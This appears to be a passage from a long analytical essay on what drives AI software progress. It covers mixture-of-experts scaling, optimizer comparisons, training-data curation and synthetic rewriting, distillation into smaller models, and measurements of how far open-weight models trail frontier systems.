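A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore store more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. Based on earlier studies, Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain, but larger experiments suggest that the gain grows with scale.

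For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Ant Group trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They varied the number of experts while keeping compute per token constant, and compared budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At every budget, loss fell as the share of active experts fell, down to the lowest share they tried, 0.8 percent. For any given design, the advantage over a dense model grew with compute. With about 3 percent of experts active, their fitted coefficients imply that this advantage grows by roughly a quarter for each tenfold rise in compute. The gain from LSTMs to Transformers roughly doubles over the same range.

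Tian and colleagues' formula predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP. To check it, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks with about a seventh of the compute.

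This extrapolation covers a factor of about 30, so it is far safer than extending the LSTM curve. But comparing a single pair of models can confirm only the size of the gain at one budget, not that the gain grows with scale. GPT-4 also used well over a thousand times as much compute as this prediction covers. The saving does not extend to memory, since the developer must store all 17.5 billion parameters.

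Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses these results to argue that Gundlach and colleagues understate the role of scale. If so, the comparison with dense Transformers would show slow growth instead of none. However, the theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents for mixtures as for dense models when size is measured by active parameters, and finds conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants. Tian's measurements are the better guide to the budgets they cover, but they can't show whether the advantage keeps growing at the frontier.

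### Optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns the errors in each training step into adjustments to the model's parameters. AdamW has long been the standard. Newer optimizers such as Muon adjust whole matrices of parameters together instead of each parameter separately. Their developers have often claimed that these optimizers halve the training needed.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each one carefully, and found smaller gains that shrink with scale. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as many tokens as the best alternatives in models of 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion. Many of the larger claims came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast in a small model.

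Other experiments report larger savings. *Muon* (2025) found that the Muon optimizer needs 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's compute, with a slightly larger saving in bigger models. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) measured a 1.55-fold saving for Muon and a twofold saving for a modified version, but at only one level of loss, so these figures can't show whether the gain grows with scale. The result from Wen and colleagues deserves more weight because of their tuning, though their largest models were also far smaller than frontier systems.

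Research on scaling exponents mostly suggests that better optimizers give a roughly constant gain across scales. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the AdamW and SGD curves had nearly the same slope. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) found that, after tuning, loss fell as D^(−1/3) with all seven optimizers it compared. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) found that fitting separate exponents for each optimizer gave unreliable results. A formula with shared exponents worked better. In that formula, each optimizer multiplies the effective model size and amount of data by constants.

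The main contrary result comes from a simplified mathematical model of learning. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) obtained a scaling exponent of 0.31 with an advanced optimizer and 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent. They leave open whether this result holds for large language models.

Using fewer operations or tokens also doesn't guarantee a faster run. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found in small experiments that Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data. But AdamW was ahead on language when the two were compared by training time, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. Better implementations can reduce that overhead to less than 10 percent, according to earlier work cited by Wen and colleagues. Even then, the overhead could cancel out a 1.1-fold token advantage.

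## What better training data does, in text and in images

The best optimizers in those experiments saved about half of the training compute. Choosing different training text can save more. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), an Apple study that trained more than 500 language models, found that models trained on its best selection of web pages needed about a fifth of the compute to match models trained on unselected pages.

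Data curation means filtering, deduplicating, mixing, rewriting or generating training data to make it more useful. During pre-training, a model uses as much compute on a token from an online shop's product list as on one from a biology textbook, so curation changes which tokens the model uses its compute to predict.

### From a web crawl to a training set

Most collections of pre-training text start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The first step is extraction, which separates the readable text from each page's code. Mistakes here leave menus and broken sentences in the text, and the model learns to predict those too. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project for comparing curation methods, offers researchers 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl's pages up to the end of 2022.

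Simple rules then discard whole pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measures how much text each rule leaves when applied alone. A filter for English leaves 28 percent of the tokens. A rule against pages that repeat lines or phrases leaves 45 percent, and a rule that requires a few common English words such as "the" and "with" leaves 50 percent. Together, these and similar rules leave 13 percent and roughly reproduce RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset.

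Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. Without it, a page that appears on a hundred sites counts a hundred times, and training uses compute to memorise its wording. Datasets differ in how thoroughly they are deduplicated. Nvidia removed near-copies across all of Nemotron-CC, while DataComp-LM's version of RefinedWeb still contains many among its 24 trillion tokens.

A quality classifier then scores each remaining page by how closely it resembles examples of good text. DataComp-LM's classifier learned from answers on a Reddit forum for simple explanations and from a collection of instructions with model answers. After deduplication and filtering with this classifier, about 2 percent of the original tokens remain. FineWeb-Edu, another dataset from 2024, uses a language model's ratings to find educational pages.

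The Apple study compared models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with and without DataComp-LM's classifier. With the classifier, the average score on ten standard benchmarks rose only from 63.3 to 64.8, but the score on the academic test MMLU rose from 54.6 to 63.1. Scores for trivia questions and everyday common sense hardly changed. The classifier had apparently shifted the training text toward explanations and textbook knowledge, which help with only some tests.

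Domain mixing sets the share of each subject or source, such as code, mathematics or encyclopaedia articles. The right mix also depends on what the developer wants the model to do. In the Apple study, selecting web pages that resembled computer code lowered the average score on the ten benchmarks to 52.3, from 56.0 without selection. Selecting pages that resembled mathematics exercises raised it to 60.4. None of the ten benchmarks involves writing programs, so the scores would not reflect most of what a model learns from code-like text.

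Patel and Han found something similar in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. Models trained on the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, code, patents and legal opinions, did worse on their English question-answering tests than models trained on a 2019 collection of pages linked from Reddit. Patel and Han expect the Pile to do better in larger training runs because it contains far more text.

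Some subjects and languages have too little text to fill their intended share of the training data, so the developer has to repeat it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) extends scaling laws to this case, where one kind of data is plentiful and the others are scarce. It cites earlier work in which good text in one language partly made up for missing text in another.

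### Rewritten and synthetic text

Filtering can only choose among existing pages, but developers also use language models to rewrite pages as summaries, lessons, or questions with answers. They try to keep the facts while putting them in a more compact or useful form for training.

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, tested this in *BeyondWeb* (2025) by training models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each. The model trained on lightly curated web text from the RedPajama collection averaged 56.6 percent across 14 benchmarks. Replacing 40 percent of that text with BeyondWeb's rewritten text raised the average to 63.7 percent. The BeyondWeb model matched the RedPajama model's final score after 23 billion tokens, a 7.7-fold reduction.

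That figure overstates the effect of rewriting, because BeyondWeb started from a better selection of pages than RedPajama and the saving excludes the compute used for rewriting. A fairer comparison is with Nemotron-CC's rewritten text, which also came from selected pages. Training on that text gave a score of 61.1 percent, which BeyondWeb matched with 2.7 times fewer tokens.

Smaller experiments in *BeyondWeb* help to separate the causes. They used a model with one billion parameters and a budget of 20 billion tokens. In most of them, half the budget went to the same kind of high-quality web text and only the other half changed:

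| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of good web text, seen twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion different tokens of web text | 46.2% |
| Web text plus a model's continuations of it | 46.2% |
| Web text plus summaries | 46.7% |
| Web text plus synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories (Cosmopedia) | 47.1% |
| Web text plus rewritten low-quality pages | 48.6% |
| Web text plus rewritten versions of the same good pages | 49.2% |
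| Web text plus BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Differences of half a point are too small to support strong conclusions. But rewriting the same good pages raised the score by 3.7 points more than training on them twice, and it also did better than training on 20 billion tokens of different web text.

If the gain from rewriting depended on copying a much stronger model, rewriting couldn't move the frontier, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. Distillation has the same limit. DatologyAI found little benefit from using a rewriting model larger than 3 billion parameters, which suggests that rewriting doesn't need an exceptional model. However, the model trained in these experiments was smaller than 3 billion parameters, and the rewriting model had learned from far more text than the 20 billion tokens in the test, so it may have added knowledge of its own. An experiment in which a model rewrites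 text for a larger successor would be more informative.

Developers can also ask a model to write text from scratch. Microsoft's early Phi models, with fewer than 2 billion parameters, learned from a mixture of synthetic and web text and outperformed models up to ten times larger, according to *BeyondWeb*. This mainly made existing capability cheaper, since larger models already had those abilities. Synthetic text of this kind also inherits the errors and gaps of the model that wrote it, and good generating models are expensive to run. Cosmopedia, a dataset of such text, has only about 27 billion tokens, so DatologyAI had to repeat it in its longer training runs.

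Rewriting is easier to scale because the web supplies the variety. Nemotron-CC contains 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, produced by a model that rewrote the best pages in five different styles and the worst pages once. *BeyondWeb* also lists Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using rewritten text or benefiting from it. Leading developers therefore seem to think rewriting is worthwhile in large runs, but this doesn't show how much it contributes. The controlled BeyondWeb runs with 8 billion parameters used about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of what GPT-4 used. BeyondWeb's advantage over RedPajama stayed at about 7 points from the smallest model to the largest, so the gain shows no sign of fading within that range.

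### When a strict filter stops helping

Strict filtering leaves little data. DataComp-LM's filtered dataset has about 3.8 trillion tokens, which Mohri and colleagues note is too few to train a trillion-parameter model under Chinchilla scaling, even with some repetition. Developers often want even more data than the Chinchilla-optimal amount, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Patel and Han estimate that frontier models use up to 100 times that amount.

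A developer with a large budget must therefore repeat the filtered data or accept worse data. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that after a language model has made about four passes over its training data, further repetition adds very little compared with new text.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, built this decline into a scaling law. They worked with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Their data was a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, the image counterpart of DataComp-LM. For data that the model sees for the first time, they wrote

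error = a × n^b + d

where n is the number of pairs seen, a is a constant and d is the irreducible error. The exponent b is negative, and better data has a more negative b. On later passes the exponent shrinks toward zero:

exponent on pass k + 1 = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here τ is the half-life, the number of repetitions after which the exponent has halved. A more varied dataset has a longer half-life.

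They ranked the pairs by how well each caption matched its image. The best tenth had an exponent of −0.18, and the fourth-best tenth had −0.10. If the half-life is four repetitions, the exponent of the best tenth falls to −0.09 on the fifth pass, so fresh pairs from the fourth-best tenth become slightly more useful. In the actual fits, the best tenth also fell behind after about the fourth pass.

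The best filter therefore depends on the budget. The next table applies the fitted ImageNet accuracy curves to three budgets and shows how often the model would see each pair.

| Budget (pairs seen) | Passes over top 10% | Passes over top 20% | Passes over top 30% | Best filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 million | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | Top 10% |
| 200 million | 16 | 8 | 5 | Top 20% |
| 640 million | 50 | 25 | 17 | Top 30% |

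Training runs at the smallest and largest of these budgets confirmed the choice of filter. A developer who picked a filter in a small run and kept it for a large one would have used the wrong filter in the large run.

Language models show the same tendency. In the Apple study, keeping the top 3 percent of tokens worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP. Extrapolating from experiments of up to about 10²² FLOP, the study predicted that keeping the top 30 percent would work best at 10²³ FLOP. The trend appeared even when no model saw the same text twice, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. Larger models also seem to benefit more from variety.

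These figures imply that the best share to keep rises tenfold when compute rises a thousandfold. If that continued, keeping the whole pool would be best from about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the largest current training runs. The pool had already been filtered with simple rules like those of RefinedWeb, so only the quality classifier would become unnecessary. Nobody has tested this at that scale, and the trend may well not continue.

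Mohri and colleagues tested whether even the simple rules would eventually do harm. They took 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text, applied five filters of increasing strictness, and trained models of different sizes on each version for many passes. They measured the models' loss on cleaner text, including educational pages. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing better when trained on the raw text than on the more loosely filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the raw text than on any of the five filtered versions.

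Even text that looks worthless could help. The researchers added web pages with shuffled words, so that the model could learn which words occur together but not how sentences work. With enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with these pages than without them, except at the largest dose, where training stopped before the model could catch up. Strings of random letters mostly did little harm to large models.

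Mohri and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model. Suppose the data contains k unrelated prediction tasks and the model has rank r, which limits how many of them it can represent. If r is smaller than k, the model cannot represent every task and leaves out the least important ones. Once r reaches k, the model can represent them all, and the junk data no longer hurts its performance. Real language models are far more complicated, but the experiments fit this account, since bad data harmed small models but mostly did not harm large ones.

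The compute needed for raw text to outperform filtered text rises quickly with the amount of data. For a model with a billion parameters, raw text outperformed text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating these results to all 240 trillion tokens puts the crossover near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current pre-training runs (about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP). This estimate extrapolates very far from results on dense models, and it excludes mixture-of-experts models, synthetic text and post-training.

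A fixed filter helps less as compute grows and can eventually hurt, whereas the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grows with compute. Fixed filters therefore mainly help small developers. Leading developers can keep some of the benefit by loosening the filter as their compute budgets grow. In the Apple study, selected data still gave better results at 6 × 10²² FLOP, the largest scale at which models were trained.

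### Image and text models

The image-caption experiments also show when curation raises scores and when it only saves compute. LAION, a widely used image-text dataset, keeps about a tenth of the available pairs. When Goyal and colleagues trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, a similar filter raised average accuracy on 18 visual tasks by 7.5 points with the same compute. But beyond about 450 million pairs, the model trained on unfiltered data was better. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times.

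This reversal might come later in a larger pool. CLIP learns by comparing each image with many captions, so ten times as many pairs allow a hundred times as many comparisons, and the data may stay useful through more repetitions. Goyal and colleagues' formula also predicted the errors of existing models trained on up to 34 billion pairs, which suggests that repetition matters in much larger runs too.

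Curation may also have helped OpenAI, the early leader in this field. Researchers on the open project OpenCLIP tried to match OpenAI's original CLIP with a curated public dataset, but their models still did worse. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign of how much curation matters. They also cite measurements in which error fell faster with OpenAI's private data than with LAION's. This suggests that better data gave OpenAI higher scores and that the open project was mainly trying to catch up. But the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and these models are far from today's frontier.

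For models that learn from text and images together, the best evidence is about scaling rather than curation. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder*, the 2026 study described earlier, found a scaling exponent about twice as large for mixed data as for text. At those exponents, a curation method worth ten times the compute would remove about 28 percent of the reducible loss on mixed data and 15 percent on text. Better data could therefore improve multimodal models more than text models, if the gain survives at large scale.

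### How much of software progress comes from data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* summarises his case. Developers have moved from raw web pages to processed and often synthetic text that targets the tasks they care about. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including training environments for AI agents, and Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

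Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host and co-author of the experiment with Han, made a similar argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). A person hears or reads perhaps 200 million words before adulthood, while frontier models learn from tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data. He thinks developers have mainly given them more and better data. Larger models can't close the gap, because the Chinchilla formula has separate terms for model size and data. Patel calculates that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss.

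His other evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect a model's outputs and train on them, but they can't copy its training settings that way. If the settings mattered most, catching up should be harder. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because competitors also learn from published research and from staff who change companies. Progress in data gives a leader only a brief advantage where the data is easy to copy.

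Patel and Han tested the claim directly by also training each model recipe on public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Going from the oldest dataset to the newest gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, compared with 3.7-fold from better recipes. That is about 1.5-fold a year from data and 1.2-fold a year from recipes.

But the two gains overlap. If they multiplied, they would give a 44-fold gain, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. This is consistent with the smaller joint gain, because effects that add in scores don't have to multiply in compute. As a result, no single percentage describes how much of the progress came from data.

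*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives data a much smaller role, estimating the gain from data selection at no more than threefold. Gundlach and colleagues left this estimate out of their main total because they considered it too uncertain. They note that DataComp-LM's creators claim a tenfold gain for their dataset, but that most older web datasets in the same comparison are within a factor of three of one another.

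Apple's results can be used to check the threefold limit. On the same pool, Apple's best selection was 4.7 times as efficient as no selection and 1.8 times as efficient as DataComp-LM's classifier, which makes the classifier about 2.6 times as efficient as no selection. The same calculation gives 1.9 on Nvidia's pool. A limit of three is therefore reasonable for one good classifier at these scales, but too low for the whole curation process.

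Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Patel and Han included a newer dataset, used less compute and measured benchmark scores. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss, which isn't a fair way to compare datasets because some text is easier to predict. Results also depend heavily on the benchmark. In the Apple study, selecting data from Nvidia's pool had the same effect as using 10.4 times as much compute on easy science questions, but only 1.8 times as much on a test of working out what pronouns refer to.

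Data's share of progress also depends on the period measured. Combining a threefold gain from data with Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold total for 2012 to 2023 makes data about 12 percent of the progress on a logarithmic scale. With Patel and Han's 12-fold gain, the share is 23 percent. However, most of the 3,360-fold total comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which leading developers had done by 2019. Since then, data has plausibly contributed more than changes in model design, at least in small pre-training runs.

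Public data improvements still can't explain the fastest estimates of software progress. At tenfold a year, the best guess in Epoch AI's essay, software would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. According to the essay, better data is a likely source of much of this, but it's doubtful that the gains from data are large enough to explain the full improvement, because some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and distilled models still found very fast progress. Private datasets, synthetic text and post-training may account for part of the difference, but Patel and Han tested none of them.

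### Data that resembles the test

Data selection can also inflate benchmark scores. The Apple study is a useful example because its method openly targets benchmarks. The method converts benchmark questions and a sample of web pages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the pages by similarity to the questions. A small classifier is trained to predict this ranking and then applied to the whole pool. Leaked answers don't explain the gains, because the researchers used only the benchmarks' training questions, and removing pages that overlapped with the test questions barely changed the results.

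When the method targeted the ten standard benchmarks, the average score on them rose from 63.3 without selection to 66.5. This model outscored the one trained on DataComp-LM's selection on those ten benchmarks, but did worse on 39 others, scoring 44.2 compared with 46.3.

The model trained on pages selected for the 39 other benchmarks gives an idea of how much of the gain is real. It scored 65.0 on the ten standard tests, a gain of 1.7 points, compared with 3.2 from targeting those tests directly. On Nvidia's pool, the gains were 1.7 and 2.6 points. So between half and two thirds of the improvement carried over to tests that the selection hadn't targeted. Mohri and colleagues cite a less encouraging result from Saada and colleagues (2025), who found that quality classifiers can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text.

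This kind of inflation can make a frontier model appear to have advanced further than it has, as well as making catch-up look faster. The Apple results suggest that inflation accounts for a substantial part of the measured gain, but not all of it. Even the 39 other benchmarks are short academic tests, so they provide little evidence about whether better pre-training data helps with long practical tasks.

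## How smaller models inherit the abilities of larger ones

Training data can also come from a better model. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The student is usually smaller and so cheaper to run. It also learns quickly, because it copies behaviour that the teacher acquired in a much longer and more expensive training run.

### What the student learns from

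A teacher can provide probabilities, finished answers or written reasoning. The older method uses probabilities. Ordinary training text shows a model only the word the writer chose, but a teacher gives a probability for every word it knows, so the student also sees which other words would have been nearly right. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sentence that ends with "the beginning of a beautiful" and a missing word. The teacher, a Google model called BERT that fills in missing words, gave high probabilities to "day" and "life" and much smaller ones to "future", "story" and "world". A student can learn from this one sentence that all five words fit.

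The student's training minimises

distillation loss = −Σ tᵢ × log(sᵢ)

where tᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and sᵢ is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. During training, both models divide their raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. If one word scores four points above another, it is about 55 times as likely at T = 1 but only 2.7 times as likely at T = 4. A higher temperature therefore gives the student more information about the unlikely words.

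DistilBERT has half of BERT's layers and 66 million parameters instead of 110 million. It ran 60 percent faster and kept 97 percent of BERT's score on GLUE, a set of nine language tests (77.0 compared with 79.5). The loss was uneven across the tests, with a drop from 69.3 to 59.9 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

Training DistilBERT took eight GPUs about 90 hours, or 720 GPU-hours. Sanh and colleagues compare this with RoBERTa, a related model that took 1,024 GPUs a day to train. DistilBERT used about 3 percent as many GPU-hours. But RoBERTa wasn't DistilBERT's teacher, so these figures don't show that DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of its teacher's compute.

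The student's layers also started as copies of every second layer of BERT. Starting from random parameters instead lowered its GLUE score by 3.7 points, while removing the distillation loss lowered it by 3.0. So copying the parameters mattered at least as much as training the student to match BERT's output probabilities.

A competitor who can only send questions to a model gets mainly text back. Distillation now often means collecting a teacher's answers, or the reasoning it writes before answering, and training the student to predict that text. Some researchers think "distillation" should refer only to the older method.

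### What DeepSeek's small models gained

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and learned to do so largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek then trained several smaller models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, compares R1 with four of these smaller models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The comparison uses AIME, a difficult mathematics competition; MATH, an easier set of competition problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

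| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it stores far more parameters than the 37 billion it uses for each token. The 7B student kept 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only about 70 percent on the two harder tests. The MATH score alone would greatly overstate how well a smaller model retains a larger one's abilities.

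The student models learned to reason with very little extra training. R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first version of R1, made about 5.3 million attempts at problems over 10,400 training steps, based on figures in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Distilling R1 into a smaller model takes around 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI. For the 14B student, the usual estimate (6 × parameters × tokens) gives about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Alibaba used to pre-train it. This estimate excludes the compute needed to generate the reasoning that the student trains on.

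The saving looks much smaller if we count pre-training. R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and the 14B student took 2.5 times less. The student also scored 10 points lower than R1 on AIME and 12 points lower on GPQA.

DeepSeek also tried the same reinforcement learning directly on a small model, but *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the distilled models did better. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained this way "may not even achieve the performance of distillation" (quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026). A likely reason is that a small model seldom solves a hard problem by itself, so it gets few rewards to learn from. The teacher's reasoning shows it solutions it would rarely have found.

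Evidence on a wider range of abilities is less complete. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size using a sixth as many training tokens, but part of that saving may come from other improvements. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, although the mini models often do worse at recalling facts. From such examples, Ho guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad set of abilities by a factor of several, but probably not ten.

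### Why the stronger model has to come first

Distillation is the clearest case of the access effect because it needs a teacher model that already has the ability. Leading companies also use it, routinely training smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of their largest ones, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes. This can improve the models that customers use, and even a company's best public model if the teacher is too expensive to release. But the company had already advanced the frontier when it trained the teacher.

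A student model trained on everything its teacher produces also learns the teacher's mistakes. It can do better if a checker removes the wrong answers first. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem on 40 percent of its attempts. With 16 attempts at each problem, it will almost always produce at least one correct solution. A student trained only on correct solutions may then succeed on more than 40 percent of its first attempts. The improvement comes from the checker, which supplies information that the teacher didn't have.

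On AIME, R1-Zero got 77.9 percent of its single attempts right, but 86.7 percent when it gave the most common answer among 16 attempts. A student model that learned to give that majority answer in one attempt would beat its teacher's single attempts by almost nine points.

DeepSeek used filtering of this kind on the way from R1-Zero to the final R1. The company first trained a model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and applied reinforcement learning. It then generated many answers, kept the good ones, trained on those together with material on other subjects, and finished with more reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the result as inheriting R1-Zero's reasoning abilities. The two models are the same size:

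| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO (Chinese mathematics competition) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| GPQA (science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |

R1 scored much higher than its predecessor in programming but lower on science and one of the mathematics tests. Many steps changed at once, so nobody can tell how much the filtering contributed. The comparison shows that a model can start from an earlier model's abilities and go beyond them, though here the student was no smaller than the teacher and received much more training.

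Filtering is also limited because if the teacher never solves a problem, the checker has no correct solutions to keep. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel similarly argues that reinforcement learning requires a model to already have some chance of finding the correct solution.

### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so researchers can test how far these models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measures the lag on the ECI and, in separate work listed in its *Open-weight models*, on hacking and visual reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. These lags reflect every way of catching up, not only distillation.

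| Comparison | Source | Date | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that run on one gaming GPU | Epoch AI | August 2025 | 6–12 months |
| Open models, general ability (ECI) | Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open models, short hacking tasks | AISI | July 2026 | 4–5 months |
| Open models, attacks on simulated networks | AISI | July 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open models, reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
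| Open models, hacking index | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The four-month figure depends on a generous test. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and looks for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It resamples the benchmark scores many times, and the open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. Noisy scores therefore make the lag look shorter. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag grows to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

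Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly. Interconnects adds that the ECI tests programming with simple, standard tools, while developers train their models to work inside more elaborate software such as Claude Code. The lag in everyday use could therefore differ from the measured one.

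The gaming-GPU result is closer to a test of how well abilities fit into small models. A single card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be longer. Even so, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) points out that no fixed level of ability will keep a company ahead for long.

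AISI found that how far open models lagged behind closed ones depended on the length of the task. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on the network as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the network than the weaker Sonnet 4.5. AISI has few such networks and considers the network results the weaker evidence. Through most of 2025 it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap in hacking had narrowed. But neither open model had to match the large jump that AISI saw in closed models in April 2026 to get these results.

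How close Moonshot's Kimi K3, a newer open model, comes to the leading American models depends on the test. When it was released in July 2026, it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But when AISI and its American counterpart tested it on hacking, they found it far behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. A student model learns best the tasks its developer chose to query the teacher model on, so it could do well on familiar tests and still have large gaps elsewhere.

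### What fast catch-up shows

Patel argues that the short lag points to data, which competitors can copy, and his argument also applies to reinforcement learning. He sees reinforcement learning as a way of producing data, in which the developer uses compute to find good solutions and then trains the model on them. A competitor that collects those solutions gets the results without doing the search itself.

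There is some evidence of copying on this scale. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times what it takes to distil R1. Ho considers such copying the most convincing explanation of how companies with little compute might keep up.

A teacher model's outputs reflect everything that went into it, including its size and training algorithms, so a student's success in learning from them doesn't show that data made the teacher good. If a better network design lets the teacher solve harder problems, a competitor can train a student on those solutions and benefit from the design without knowing what it is.

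Training methods also spread. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its own pre-trained model using reinforcement learning, with no worked examples of reasoning to imitate in post-training. R1-Zero reached about the level of an early version of OpenAI's o1 within months of o1's release. Its pre-training data may have included text from other models, so imitation may have contributed, but DeepSeek had clearly reproduced a method. In biology, a small team of academics came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein structure prediction system, AlphaFold 2, within seven months and with limited public information. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, in both directions.

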